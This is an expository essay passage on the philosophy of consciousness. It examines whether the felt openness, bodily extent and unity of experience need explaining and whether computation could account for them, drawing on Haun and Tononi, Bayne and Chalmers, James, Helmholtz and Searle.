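# The felt openness and unity of experience, and whether computation can account for them

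## What openness, bodily extent and unity mean, and what it would take to compute them

The openness, bodily extent and unity of experience are features of its overall layout. A visual scene seems to spread out with no edge around it, the body seems to fill a volume, and everything a person experiences at one moment seems present together. These features are *phenomenal*, meaning they concern what an experience is like for whoever has it. Philosophers and neuroscientists disagree about what produces them, including whether a computation could. Some doubt that experience has them to the degree people suppose.

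A person lying on their back in a field on a clear afternoon sees almost entirely blue, apart from one cloud and some blurred grass at the bottom of their view. They feel the ground under their back and the weight of their legs, and they are slightly hungry. They hear a tractor running somewhere behind their head, and they are half thinking about the drive home. Everything they experience at that moment, considered as a single whole, is their *phenomenal field*.

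### A sky with no edge

Haun and Tononi (2019), in *Why Does Space Feel the Way it Does?*, analysed a similar scene, the night sky, as a canvas on which an observer can pick out "spots" anywhere and of any size, from a single star to the whole sky. Each spot overlaps itself, and each includes smaller spots or lies inside bigger ones (inclusion). Each spot also partly overlaps another so that the shared part is itself a spot (connection), and joins with another to make a spot (fusion). Haun and Tononi argue that these relations give the canvas its *extendedness*, the felt quality of being spread out in space. The relations hold even when nothing stands out. An empty blue sky still feels wide, and a bird that enters it appears at a place that was already there in the experience.

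They add that the canvas seems to have no boundary, because there is no further canvas outside it. *Openness* means that the phenomenal field has no felt edge, and the person experiences nothing as lying beyond it.

*Corrections to* (2024), a correction to a widely cited review of peripheral vision, puts the limit of human sight at about 107° to each side of the point one is looking at, which is slightly more than half a circle in all. Koenderink, van Doorn and Wagemans (2024), in *Varieties of pictorial vision*, asked 93 people to show on a laptop screen how wide their visual field seemed to them, and the answers ran fairly evenly from 86° to 202°. Most participants had no trouble with the task, which counts slightly against the claim that there is no felt edge, since a width has to stop somewhere. But the experimenters had told them the optical facts beforehand, and some participants evidently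 reasoned their way to a number.

Careful introspection gives conflicting results too. The psychologist James Gibson, quoted in Serrahima's *Sensory fields* (2022), held that anyone who keeps their eyes still and attends to the periphery can find the boundaries of the visual field, though they are blurred and hard to notice. Matthew Soteriou, whose view Cavedon-Taylor discusses in *Sensorimotor Expectations and the Visual Field*, thinks that we see the region ahead as part of a larger region, with a sense that there is more to see. The limit, whatever it is, is not itself something in view. McGinn points out in *Knowledge of One's Visual Field* that no bright line runs around the scene.

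Soteriou's observation is compatible with openness if we distinguish the visual field from the phenomenal field. The person hears the tractor behind their head, and Wilson (2023) argues in *The Auditory Field* that hearing is as richly spatial as sight. The person's sense that there is more field behind them to look at is also part of their experience. So sight can have a felt limit while the phenomenal field has none. Gibson's observation is harder to accommodate, at least for anyone who wants to say that the *visual* field seems edgeless.

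A more deflationary reading of openness is that the person simply fails to register an edge. *The Invisibility of Scotomas I* describes three patients with retinitis pigmentosa, an eye disease that had left them with central fields only 5°, 10° and 20° across. All three denied any restriction of their visual field. Since the impression of an unrestricted field can survive the loss of most of the field, it is a poor guide to how far the field extends.

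### The body as a volume

The person's body also feels spread out, and Haun and Tononi call it extended in the same sense. The body's felt space has depth, with a front, a back and something in between. *The vestibular system*, a paper on the sense of balance and bodily self-consciousness, points out that no single sense encodes such a volume, so the brain has to combine touch, limb position, sight and balance.

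Felt bodily space also differs from the sky in having an outside. Serrahima, drawing on the philosopher Michael Martin, notes that people see empty space between things but feel space only where their body occupies it. Felt bodily space is therefore extended but not open, and an explanation of one property need not explain the other.

*Can we tell where our bodies end and the external world begins?* (Blaise, Clark and Saal, 2025) reports a test of how accurately people can locate the boundary of their own bodies. The researchers touched participants at two points at once, out of their sight, and asked whether the midpoint of the line between the touches lay inside or outside the body. A three-dimensional scan gave the correct answer. For the hand, across 39 participants, the average bias in placing the boundary was 0.4 mm, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Their uncertainty, measured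 as the distance over which "outside" answers rose from 25% to 75%, averaged 4.9 mm. Participants with unusual anatomy at a tested spot tended to answer as if they had the usual shape, which suggests that they relied on a stored model of a typical body as well as their own sensations.

None of this establishes that people feel a filled volume at ordinary moments, and the evidence for a constantly felt volume is much weaker than the evidence for an accurate body model. William James thought that whatever else we are aware of, we are also aware of our posture to some degree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bodily Awareness* (2011) discusses his view alongside a study by Eric Schwitzgebel, who gave people a device that beeped at random and asked whether they had been feeling anything in their left foot just before the beep. Their answers varied widely, and one participant reported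 a sensation only 16% of the time. According to *Attention in Bodily Awareness*, a person who attends to one body part is not usually conscious of the rest.

### Present together

The sky, the ground, the tractor and the thought about the drive home all seem to be there together. *What is the Unity of Consciousness?* (Bayne and Chalmers, 2003) distinguishes several things this could mean.

The whiteness and the shape of the cloud have *objectual unity*: the person experiences both as belonging to one object. The whiteness of the cloud and the noise of the tractor do not, but they may still have *spatial unity*, since the person experiences the cloud as ahead and the tractor as behind in the same space. A thought about the drive home does not seem to be anywhere in that space, and Bayne and Chalmers make the same point about melancholy. *Qualities, subjectivity and spatial extension* holds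 instead that all conscious content is spatially extended. Two experiences have *subject unity* if the same subject has both at the same time. All the experiences in the scene have this by definition, so it cannot be what people find remarkable.

*Phenomenal unity* is the relation between a person's experiences when there is something it is like to have them together. For example, there is something it is like to see the sky while hearing the tractor, as well as something it is like to have each experience. Bayne and Chalmers describe this as both experiences falling within one encompassing conscious state. That one person has both experiences does not trivially imply that they are unified. Thomas Nagel, for example, argued that the unity of consciousness can break down, and the usual example is patients whose cerebral hemispheres have been surgically disconnected. Bayne and Chalmers suspect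 that phenomenal unity cannot break down, but they treat this as a substantive claim that someone could deny.

Bayne and Chalmers also distinguish phenomenal unity from *access unity*, which two experiences have when the person can report and reason about their contents together. They illustrate the distinction with a 1960 experiment in which George Sperling flashed three rows of four letters for a quarter of a second, then played a tone that told viewers which row to report. Viewers got an average of 3.3 of the 4 letters right, whichever row it was. Asked for the whole array, they averaged only 4.5 of the 12. On the natural reading, viewers had access to any one row but not to all three jointly, so access unity failed. Yet there was plausibly something it was like to see the whole array. Bayne and Chalmers concede that other readings are possible, for instance that reporting some letters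 destroys access to the rest.

Objectual unity is the source of the *binding problem*. Different parts of the visual system may represent colour and shape, so when someone looks at a red square beside a blue circle, the brain has to keep the red with the square and the blue with the circle. How it does this is an engineering question, and a good answer would explain why the person reports a red square and not a blue one. Why the person *experiences* the colour and shape as belonging to one thing is a separate question, because one could solve the engineering problem completely and still not know why anyone experiences the joined information at all. An answer to either question would not automatically explain phenomenal unity, which also joins the tractor to the sky.

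### Computation and computational functionalism

A computation, such as sorting a list, turns inputs into outputs by rules that you can state without mentioning what carries them out. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) uses sorting to distinguish a function from an algorithm. The function is the pairing of each unsorted list with its sorted version. An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for computing the function, and one function can have many algorithms. Bubble sort repeatedly swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order, while merge sort splits the list, sorts the pieces and joins them.

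*Implementation* is the relation between an algorithm and the physical system that carries it out. Roughly, a machine implements bubble sort if its physical states correspond to the stages of the procedure and each state causes the next as the procedure requires, including for lists the machine is never given. Philosophers disagree about whether this can be made precise. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that which algorithm a physical system is running depends on how an observer interprets it. David Chalmers and Gualtiero Piccinini reply that facts about causes or mechanisms determine which algorithm it is running.

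*Computational functionalism* is the view that performing the right computation is enough for consciousness, whatever physical system performs it. "The right computation" might mean the right function or the right algorithm. Campero and colleagues attribute the algorithmic version to Chalmers and Piccinini, among others. Neither version implies that today's computers could be conscious, because a functionalist might think the computation has to be analog (using continuously varying quantities), so an ordinary digital machine could at best emulate it.

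### Describing a field, explaining it and having one

Someone who claims to "capture" openness or unity in computational terms may mean only that mathematics can *describe* the structure of the field. Mathematics has described extendedness fairly well. *Towards a (meta-)mathematical theory of consciousness* (2024) builds on Haun and Tononi's analysis and treats the canvas as a set of points $X$ and the spots as its open sets. Connection then corresponds to intersection, fusion to union and inclusion to the subset relation. If $U$ and $V$ are overlapping spots, $U \cap V$ and $U \cup V$ are spots too. A *topology* on $X$ is a family of subsets of $X$ that contains $X$ and the empty set and is closed under finite intersections and arbitrary unions.

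The lack of a boundary follows almost immediately from this. The boundary of a set is its closure minus its interior, or the points arbitrarily close both to the set and to what is outside it. Within $X$, the whole of $X$ has no outside, so its boundary is $X \setminus X = \emptyset$. But this is true of every topological space, including a square considered on its own, so it cannot explain why a person looking at the sky feels no edge. *The One, the Many, and the Quantum* quotes a stronger remark, that nothing in geometry concerns what makes felt space distinctive.

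*Explaining* the structure means giving a mechanism or principle from which it follows. Cavedon-Taylor tries to explain the felt limit of sight in this way. He proposes that people sense there is more to see because they expect more to come into view when they move their eyes, head or body. A computational explanation could take a similar form, with a program that stores and corrects such expectations.

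The strongest claim is that running the right program would make a system *have* an open or unified field, as the person on the grass does. Koenderink and colleagues distinguish the *field of view*, the bundle of light rays that an optical system accepts, from the visual field, which is an aspect of awareness. A camera has only a field of view. Suppose a digital camera's software divides each picture into overlapping regions and records all their intersections, unions and inclusions. The relations that describe the person's sky then also hold among the camera's records, but hardly anyone would conclude that the sky seems spread out to the camera. The example shows only that a correct description of this structure in a machine is not enough to infer that the machine has the experience. A computational functionalist can agree, because the software may simply be the wrong program.

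Reproducing what people do also leaves the question open. Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *Minimal Set of Questions for Theories of Consciousness*, say it is unclear why some processing seems to require awareness in humans when artificial systems can do similar processing without it. Grasso, Haun and Tononi (2021), in *Of maps and grids*, simulated two networks that turn an eye towards a bright dot. Their wiring differed only in the middle layer, where neighbouring units were connected in one network, the "grid", but not in the other, the "map". Both networks found the dot about equally well, and their input-output profiles correlated at 0.97. Yet according to integrated information theory, which identifies an experience with a structure of causes and effects within a system, only the grid could account for felt space.

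That verdict is only as credible as the theory behind it. The networks also differ in their internal steps, so a functionalist who cares about algorithms can treat them differently too.

### Four positions

Haun and Tononi take the three features as data and hold that they require a special causal structure in the *substrate*, the physical system on which an experience depends. *Consciousness as Intrinsic Structure* (2026) restates their account of extendedness. Other theorists agree that the features are real but look for them in a physical field. One such view, listed by Campero and colleagues, is that the topology of an electromagnetic field constrains consciousness. Computational functionalists hold that the brain computes the features and that anything else performing the same computation would have them too.

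The remaining position is that these features are partly artefacts of introspection. As Bayne and Chalmers summarise his view, Daniel Dennett holds that consciousness is often or usually disunified and that much of its apparent unity is an illusion. A computational functionalist can accept much of this, since they would then have to explain only how a program produces the impression of a seamless field, rather than the field itself.

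## The case that felt space is something a theory must explain

Nineteenth-century psychologists disagreed about whether felt space needs its own explanation. Some thought that sensations are spread out from the start. Others thought that sensations at first have no size or position, and that people learn to interpret them spatially. If felt space comes entirely from learning, a theory that explained the learning might not need to explain anything more.

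### Voluminousness and local signs

In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James claimed that every sensation has some "voluminousness". A warm bath feels bigger than a pinprick, thunder sounds bigger than a squeaking slate pencil, and the flavour of roast meat seems larger than a sharp, acid one. He called this quality *extensity*, the psychologist James Ward's word, and compared it with intensity. A person can notice how loud a sound is, but can't hear it without any loudness.

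Extensity in this sense is equally vast in every direction, and at first it has no order of parts. As James sat writing near a brook, he was aware of its sound, the smell of the cedars and the comfort of his breakfast, but none of them seemed to lie beside another. He took size as given and thought that people arrive at ordinary space by dividing up these vastnesses, comparing them and fitting them together.

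James's most interesting evidence concerns the ear. If someone holds their nose, closes their mouth and blows, air presses on the eardrum and they feel something large and round inside the head, although the eardrum is hardly bigger than the nail of the little finger. If a friend silently brings a large book near their face while their eyes are closed, they feel shut in, then feel a space open up when the friend takes the book away. James argued that ordinary people never use this sensation to find out about objects, so they can't have learned to give it a spatial meaning. But people who never deliberately use the sensation have still had walls and pillows near their ears all their lives, and they could have learned the association without noticing.

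In Hermann Lotze's theory of *local signs*, each nerve ending adds a mark to its sensation, and the marks differ from place to place on the skin or retina. The marks are only labels, with no location or extent of their own. A twig brushing along the arm sets off a series of them, and people learn their spatial meaning from experience.

Hermann von Helmholtz took up this idea. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hermann von Helmholtz*, he thought that sensations are signs of objects and may resemble them as little as a written name resembles a person. Suppose someone rests two fingers on a table, feels a grain of sand under each, and judges that there are two grains. If they then hold the fingers together with one grain between them, they may have the same sensations in the same nerves, but they now judge that there is only one. They can't tell the number of grains from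 touch alone, so they also rely on their sense of where their fingers are.

That sense is already spatial, so the example can't show how anyone gets space from something non-spatial. Helmholtz relied on movement to explain that. When people run their fingers over an object, the impressions come in the same order whichever finger they use, and he thought people learn the object's layout from such sequences. He therefore took for granted qualities such as warmth and redness, their order in time, and the person's own movements.

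The opposing view was *nativism*. Gary Hatfield, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines nativists as holding that people have an inborn disposition to see a spatially organised array of coloured areas, though this disposition may take time to mature. Ewald Hering defended nativism against Helmholtz. Carl Stumpf, a student of Lotze's, dedicated his 1873 book on the psychological origin of space to Lotze, and Denis Fisette notes that the theory of local signs guided the book. Nevertheless, a German survey of the dispute, *Die Entstellung der Raumanschauung*, lists Stumpf as a nativist about both touch and sight.

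James agreed with the nativists that spatial quality is there from the start, and with Helmholtz that people have to learn spatial order. He disagreed with Helmholtz about whether learning could produce the felt spread itself or only arrange something already spread out. Someone can learn from a fixed sequence of touches which touch comes next, but it's hard to see how the sequence would make the touches feel side by side, all at once.

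Both sides could agree, though, that an adult sees a spatially organised scene. Even if Helmholtz was right about how people come to have such experiences, someone could still ask what their extendedness consists in now. Haun and Tononi give the example of a dream of a starry sky, which feels spatial even though the dreamer isn't looking at anything. Past exposure to the world shaped the dreamer's brain, but Haun and Tononi want to know what corresponds to the extendedness during the dream.

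### What a strip of sky consists of

Haun and Tononi chose space because they think introspection can take it apart. Blue just seems blue, and nobody can find parts in it, whereas anyone can attend to a patch of sky and check how it relates to other patches. A simplified version of their analysis uses a thin strip of sky. Name eight neighbouring places along it A to H, and count any unbroken run of places as a spot, so that C, CDE and the whole strip are all spots. There are 36 spots in total, and they have these relations:

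- **Reflexivity:** every spot overlaps itself.
- **Connection:** CDE partly overlaps DEF, and the shared part, DE, is a spot. CDE is itself the shared part of BCDE and CDEF.
- **Fusion:** CDE and DEF together make the spot CDEF. CDE is itself what CD and DE make together.
- **Inclusion:** CDE includes DE, and BCDEF includes CDE, so BCDEF includes DE as well. Two different spots can't include each other.

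Some of this does not apply to the whole strip or the smallest spots, because nothing is bigger than the strip and a single place has no smaller parts. Haun and Tononi then define the more familiar spatial properties of a spot using only these relations.

| Property | What it consists in | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Region | The spots it includes | For CDE: C, D, E, CD, DE and itself |
| Location | The spots that include it | For CDE: BCDE, CDEF and so on, up to the whole strip |
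| Size | How many spots it includes | 3 for CD, 10 for CDEF |
| Boundary | The smallest spots connected to it | For CDE: BC and EF |
| Distance from another spot | The smallest spot that takes in both | From BC to FG: BCDEFG |

Location works like a postal address, which places a house in a street and the street in a town.

The order of the points doesn't depend on the alphabet. Someone could shuffle the names and still recover the order from the spots, because every spot that includes both A and C also includes B, so B must lie between them. The measure of size works less well. It correctly makes CDEF bigger than CD, but it gives them sizes of 10 and 3, when CDEF looks twice as long. Haun and Tononi also suggest counting the ways of breaking a spot down into points, which doesn't obviously help.

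The relations also distinguish a line from a surface. Short overlapping spots can cover the strip with no place lying under more than two of them. When small enough overlapping spots cover a two-dimensional sky, some place always lies under at least three, much as three bricks meet at the joints of a wall.

On this analysis, a spot has a boundary where smaller spots straddle its edge. Every spot lies inside the whole strip, so nothing straddles the strip's edge and it has no boundary. The spot ABCD has a boundary on the right, DE, but none on the left. So a person whose view ends at A should feel a border between the left-hand patch and the rest of the sky, but no border on the patch's outer side. Mathematically, any space taken by itself has no boundary, but the analysis also explains what a felt edge would consist in and why the person lacks one. It assumes that the person's experience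 contains no spots past A. Anyone who agrees with Soteriou that people see the scene ahead as part of a larger region may doubt this.

### An empty screen

Haun and Tononi think all these spots are present even when someone looks at a blank screen. A bright blot on the screen, like the bird in the empty sky, appears at a spot that was already there.

Ellia, Hendren and colleagues (2021), in *Consciousness and the fallacy of misplaced objectivity*, imagine someone looking at a dark screen on which five dashed ovals flash at once. There are ten distances between the ovals, one for each pair. They argue that to see any two ovals as some distance apart, the person must also experience the spots in between, because without those spots there would be no experienced distance.

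The argument from distance is better than the one about the blot. Someone could reply to Haun and Tononi that the place came into the person's experience along with the blot. That reply doesn't work for the ovals, since the gap between them is part of how they look at that moment. Still, seeing the gap shows only that the person experiences it, not that they also experience every smaller spot inside it.

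*Consciousness as Intrinsic Structure* adds that without spatial structure colours would pile up on one another, as smells do. But it also creates a difficulty for the original analysis. It describes the felt present as made of moments that include, connect and fuse just as spots do, so these relations can't be enough to make something feel spatial. The proposed difference is that a spot "points to" itself, while a moment points away from itself, towards what has just passed. The difference between space and time now depends on the claim that every spot overlaps itself, which sounded like a truism in 2019, and it is not obvious that we can check whether a spot points to itself by looking at the sky.

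### The felt body, and space with little else in it

Haun and Tononi apply the same analysis to the body, where people feel touches and pains at particular places. An itch on the left palm is also in the left hand and on the left side of the body. The itch has a location because these larger spots include it.

Felt distances on the skin can differ from measured ones. James describes drawing two blunt points, a fixed distance apart, across someone's face so that one passes above the mouth and the other below. To the person, the two lines seem to bulge apart around the mouth. The spots analysis can allow for this because it defines distance by what lies between two felt spots rather than by physical measurement.

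The argument about the blot works less well for the body. Someone bitten on the foot by a mosquito feels the bite at a place, but they may not have been feeling that place before. James observed that people lying still often find it hard to feel the length of their back or the direction of their feet from their shoulders, and that they can feel the shape of the whole body only with a strong effort. Eric Schwitzgebel's beeper study suggests the same, at least for some people. An unfelt foot doesn't seem much like a dark patch of screen, so the case for a canvas that is always present depends mostly on vision.

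If extendedness is a quality in its own right, someone might be able to experience it with very little else. James thought it always accompanies some other quality, such as warmth or colour, and Haun and Tononi concede that nobody can see space without seeing its colour. But they predict that people experience space without any objects in some dreams and meditative states, because their theory allows neurons to support felt space while barely active. *Consciousness as Intrinsic Structure* cites 2024 work by Melanie Boly and colleagues in connection with reports of pure extendedness in deep meditation, and suggests only that the theory may be relevant to those reports.

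If the reports are accurate, they count against the idea that experiencing space is just experiencing objects in various places, but they are weaker evidence that extendedness was the *only* thing present. It's hard to describe such a state without leaving it, so the reports probably rely on memory of an experience that had little in it to remember. Meditators may also have learned from teachers or texts to describe the state as vast.

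### The argument from misplaced objectivity

None of this would matter much to a theory of consciousness if explaining what people can do with space explained everything about it. Ellia and colleagues quote Michael Cohen and Daniel Dennett, who claimed in 2011 that a scientific theory of consciousness has to be based on functions and access. On this view, once scientists have explained how people attend to things, remember them and report them, there is nothing left for science to explain.

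Ellia and colleagues reply that this confuses the explanation with the thing it explains. A scientific explanation has to be objective, but it can be an objective explanation of something subjective. They call the assumption that science can account only for objective properties the "fallacy of misplaced objectivity". Applied to space, their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. When someone looks at an empty screen, their experience has a structure, consisting of many spots related in such a way that the screen feels extended.
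2. There is a reason why it has this structure, and feels extended instead of feeling like the smell of vanilla. A theory of consciousness has to give that reason.
3. An account of spatial functions explains what the person can do, such as point to an oval, compare two distances or reach for a cup.
4. At any one time, the person can do such things with only a few of the spots and relations that they experience.
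5. So an account of spatial functions leaves the structure of felt space unexplained.

A functionalist could accept premise 2, reply that functions supply the reason, and then reasonably object to premise 4. The person can't report all ten distances between the ovals after a brief flash, but they might have been able to report whichever one an experimenter asked about, as George Sperling's viewers could report most of whichever row of letters he chose. Being able to answer any such question is also a capacity, so a functional account has to cover all the answers the person *could* have given, which is much more than they can report at one time.

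The functionalist can also pose a dilemma. If a person can check a relation between two spots by attending to it, they have access to that relation and a functional account has to cover it. If they can't check it, introspection gives them no direct reason to think it was part of their experience. Haun and Tononi acknowledge that people can introspect only coarse groups of spots and relations. They use their own theory, which they take to be the best explanation of the match between these groups and causes in the brain, to infer that individual spots and relations match such causes too. That inference might be a good one if the theory is right, but they can't use it to show that a rival theory has left something out.

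However, being able to work out an answer is different from having the whole layout present. Suppose a program stores only the coordinates of the five ovals. It can calculate any of the ten distances on request, so its answers are at least as accurate as the person's. Yet nothing in the program corresponds to the expanse between the ovals, which the person seems to see all at once. This seems to be a problem for a functionalist who considers only how a system answers questions.

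This is less of a problem for someone who cares about the algorithm. They can say this is the wrong program, and that the right one would keep a whole array of neighbouring places in use at once. Haun and Tononi would not accept this either. They point out that in a layered network of neurons no single unit encodes each distance a person experiences, and they require every experienced relation to have its own counterpart among the causes and effects in the brain. A functionalist can ask why a relation needs its own counterpart if the system can use it whenever necessary. The argument from misplaced objectivity doesn't settle this, because someone could accept all five of its steps and still think the right computation would produce felt space.

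Other functionalists would reject premise 1 and say that the rich structure is an illusion. Haun and Tononi answer that the "illusion" still feels extended, and that functionalists must still explain why it feels that way rather than another. Functionalists may reply that they only need to explain why people *judge* that it does. The disagreement is then about whether introspection is accurate, and further facts about spatial abilities won't settle it.

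### Objections to the spots

One can also accept that felt space needs an explanation but deny that it consists of spots. In *On the constitution of the concept of space*, Gangloff (2022) objects that Haun and Tononi describe how people locate things in space but leave out how space feels. He points out that any collection of things has a topology, the discrete one, in which every subset is an open set.

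Nobody thinks that a shopping list feels extended, yet selections of its items can be related in the same ways as spots on the strip of sky. If any selection from a list of eight items counts as a "spot", then two overlapping spots share a spot and together make another, and bigger spots include smaller ones.

Haun and Tononi have an answer. The abstract theory of parts and wholes lets any combination of parts count as a further part, but they count only spots that exist in the experience. On the strip, A and C belong to a single spot only if B does too, and this restriction puts the places in order. The shopping list has no such restriction, so the milk isn't *between* the eggs and the bread. But this means the three relations don't explain the order on their own, because a lot depends on which spots exist to begin with.

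Gangloff also suspects that the spots come from a habit people have forgotten they learned. They learn to divide up a scene from dealing with objects, and when they later introspect on a plain white screen, they find the divisions they learned to make. He would start from action instead. He compares moving a slide under a microscope with playing a virtual-reality game. A person's actions change a picture in both cases, but they feel that they are *in* a space only in the game. He proposes that space is what allows movement. The gap between two trees is a space because someone can walk through it, and an object looks far away when it appears much smaller than it would within reach.

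Gangloff's theory is close to Helmholtz's emphasis on movement, and it deals with depth, which Haun and Tononi leave out. Gangloff notes that when he lies down and looks at a plain blue sky, he can't tell how far away anything is. His theory explains this, since there is no object to approach. But he doesn't explain why the sky still looks wide.

The suggestion about habit is hard to assess. If people acquired the spots long ago, they could still have them now, just as someone who learned to see spatially in infancy would still see spatially as an adult. It would be more damaging if the habit operated only when a person looks for spots, because ordinary experience would then contain none. Haun and Tononi think it reasonable to infer that the spots remain when nobody is looking for them, but they can't observe this by introspection, because introspecting is a way of looking.

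Careful observers also describe the sky differently. James wrote that when we lie on our backs and look at an empty blue sky, we feel a vague vastness in three dimensions. Haun and Tononi describe the night sky as roughly a two-dimensional canvas. They all agree that the sky seems spread out, and it is reasonable to ask a theory to explain that, but they differ about what being spread out consists in. James accepted that attention can divide what we see into ever smaller portions lying side by side, more finely than with any other sense. But he thought that the vastness came first and that people divide it up afterwards, so he would probably have regarded the spots as a product of the dividing.

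## Whether an experience is a whole before it has parts

Someone could extend James's view of the sky, that the whole comes before its parts, to an entire experience. The person in the field sees the sky, hears a tractor and feels the ground. According to *atomism*, they have a separate experience of each, and their overall experience exists because something joins these together. According to *phenomenal holism*, they have one overall experience, and its parts depend on it for their existence or character. The dispute is about whether the parts explain the whole or the reverse, so an atomist needn't think the parts occur earlier in time.

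Geoffrey Lee, in *Experiences and their Parts* (2014), describes holists as treating the parts of a field of awareness as mere modifications of it. He also warns against assuming that anyone who rejects this view must think of experiences as building blocks. Bricks exist before the wall and stay the same if moved to another wall. An atomist, who rejects holism, can instead think of experiences as being like the remarks in a conversation. Each remark usually depends on those before it, and few would make sense elsewhere, but the conversation exists only because people make the remarks.

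### From "experienced together" to one total state

Bayne and Chalmers base their account of unity on a relation they call *subsumption*. A state S subsumes a state A when what it is like to have A is an aspect of what it is like to have S. For example, the experience of seeing the sky while hearing a tractor subsumes the experience of seeing the sky. They think that every state subsumes itself, that two different states can't subsume each other, and that if S subsumes R and R subsumes A, then S subsumes A.

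With these properties, they can get from pairs of experiences to a single state:

1. The person sees the sky (A), hears the tractor (B), feels the ground (C) and feels hungry (D).
2. Whenever a person has two experiences at once, there is something it is like to have both together. So one state, AB, subsumes A and B, and another, CD, subsumes C and D.
3. AB and CD are also experiences that the person has at that moment, so by premise 2 a further state subsumes both.
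4. That state therefore subsumes A, B, C and D.
5. Repeating this for the person's other experiences gives a *total state*, which subsumes everything they experience at that moment.

The argument works for any finite number of experiences. If a person had infinitely many, combining them in pairs would never reach the total state, and Bayne and Chalmers would have to assume the total state directly.

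Premise 2 doesn't follow merely from the person having both experiences. Bayne and Chalmers believe it mainly because the alternative seems impossible to imagine, which they admit isn't conclusive. The philosopher Susan Hurley considered *partial unity*, in which experience A is unified with B, and B with C, but A is not unified with C. She argued that nobody should expect to imagine what this is like, because there is nothing it is like to be partially unified. If she is right, our failure to imagine it is poor evidence that it can't happen. Split-brain patients provide better evidence, though people interpret it in very different ways.

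A total state is also compatible with atomism, just as a wall is a single thing whose existence is explained by its bricks and how they fit together. Bayne later argued for something closer to holism in two chapters of a 2010 book. In *Phenomenal Unity*, he explains unity in terms of parts and wholes instead of treating it as basic. In *The Phenomenal Field*, he claims that if consciousness is *necessarily* unified, we have to reject theories that treat fine-grained experiences as basic and start with the person's overall conscious state instead.

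This makes some sense, because if the brain produced the experiences of the sky and the tractor separately, we would expect that they could sometimes occur without being joined. But an atomist could suppose that a perception becomes conscious only by entering a system that also joins it to everything else in that system. Experiences would then always be joined, even though the parts would still explain the whole.

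### Co-consciousness as a basic relation

In *Stream of Consciousness* (2000), Barry Dainton explains unity without appealing to a further state. Two experiences are *co-conscious* when a person has them together, and he doesn't define this relation in terms of anything else. The person's experiences of the sky and the tractor are directly related in this way, and the total experience consists of experiences that are all co-conscious with one another.

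We can easily translate between the two accounts, at least for a single moment, by saying that two experiences are co-conscious if and only if some state subsumes both. Bayne and Chalmers think subsumption is more fundamental, partly because it offers more tools for analysis, but they leave the exact relation between the two ideas open. One difference is that a total state rules out partial unity, while a relation between pairs doesn't rule it out by definition.

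If togetherness is itself something people experience, it may lead to a regress. Wiese (2017) discusses a version of this problem in *Experienced Wholeness* and names it after the philosopher F. H. Bradley. Suppose the person experiences the sky, the tractor and their togetherness. Something has to unite these three, and if that is a further experienced togetherness, something has to unite all four. Dainton can reply that togetherness is *how* the person experiences the sky and the tractor, not an additional thing they experience. Wiese thinks there are at least four plausible ways to avoid the regress, so it isn't a strong reason to reject co-consciousness.

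### Building blocks and a unified field

John Searle thought that the choice between atomism and holism should affect what neuroscientists study. In a 2000 article on consciousness, he contrasted *building-block* theories with *unified-field* theories. If experience consists of building blocks such as seeing red or tasting coffee, scientists can work out how the brain produces one of them and then apply what they learn to the rest. Searle preferred the unified-field view, that perception modifies a conscious field that already exists. He described someone who wakes up in a dark, silent room and is fully conscious despite perceiving very little. When they turn on the light, their new perceptions change the experience they were already having. On this view, scientists should compare conscious brains with unconscious ones, instead of comparing people who see red with people who are awake but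 don't.

Searle thought building-block theories make an odd prediction. If scientists found the brain process that produces the experience of red and triggered it in an otherwise unconscious patient, the patient should experience red and nothing else. Searle doubted this would happen, but accepted that experiments could prove him wrong.

His doubt is reasonable, but an atomist can share it. The bulbs in a house all need a power supply, but the light still comes from the individual bulbs. Similarly, experiences of red might need a brain that is awake or dreaming. The person in the dark room also feels the bed and has thoughts, so the example doesn't show that a conscious field can exist with nothing in it.

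Bayne's discussion of *background states*, such as normal wakefulness, dreaming and delirium, supports the view that experiences depend on these states in a limited way. In *The Phenomenal Field*, he points out that a person can't reflect clearly in delirium but can feel a pinprick while awake, dreaming or hypnotised. So feeling a pinprick may require some background state, but not a particular one.

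### How much a part depends on its whole

A grey square looks lighter on a black background than on a white one. This illustrates *weak holism*, the view that the parts of an experience influence one another. *Strong holism* is the view that no part could exist outside the whole it belongs to.

Colour contrast supports weak holism but gives some evidence against strong holism. A grey patch on a white background can look just as light as a physically darker grey patch on a black background, so the same apparent lightness seems to occur in two different wholes.

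Bayne and Chalmers discuss a more promising example for strong holism, which they take from Dainton. In a Kanizsa figure, three black discs with missing wedges make viewers see the edges of a triangle that nobody has drawn. Perhaps nobody could experience edges of that special kind without experiencing the discs. If so, having one experience would require having the other, even though the experience of the edges doesn't include the experience of the discs. Bayne and Chalmers call this *gestalt unity*, but are not sure it ever occurs. Even if it does, they think most pairs of experiences lack it. There seems to be no good reason why someone looking at a red book while a bird sings couldn't have had a visually identical experience in silence.

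The philosopher Aron Gurwitsch gave a more general argument for holism, based on Gestalt psychology. He held that a part's place in the whole makes it what it is. In a row of vertical lines that fall into pairs, a person sees one line *as* the right-hand member of its pair. Gurwitsch thought that being the right-hand member is part of how the line looks, not just a judgement added to a sensation, so the line would look different if it stood alone.

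However, Gurwitsch didn't think everything a person experiences is connected this closely. He distinguished the *theme*, which the person is attending to, from the *thematic field*, which contains whatever seems relevant to the theme, and the *margin*, which contains whatever else is present. If the person in the field is studying the shape of the cloud, the tractor is in the margin. So Gurwitsch's argument applies to how parts of the cloud depend on one another, but it doesn't imply that the cloud would look different without the tractor.

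Miyahara and Witkowski (2018), in *The integrated structure of consciousness*, use Gurwitsch's work to criticise integrated information theory, which starts from supposedly self-evident claims about experience. One of these is that every experience is integrated. They point out that this could mean either that an experience is a complex of parts that something binds together, or that it is a Gestalt whose parts depend on the whole. They argue for the Gestalt reading, and claim that what a person experiences and the attitude they take to it also depend on each other. The claim that experience is integrated is therefore less obvious than it looks, since people can accept it while disagreeing about what it means.

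### A note alone and in a melody

Suppose someone hears a piano play the A above middle C, first on its own and then near the end of a tune in B flat major. In the tune, the A is just below the home note of the key, so it sounds as though it has to rise to B flat. At the end of a tune in A major, the same note sounds settled, although its frequency is about 440 Hz in all three cases.

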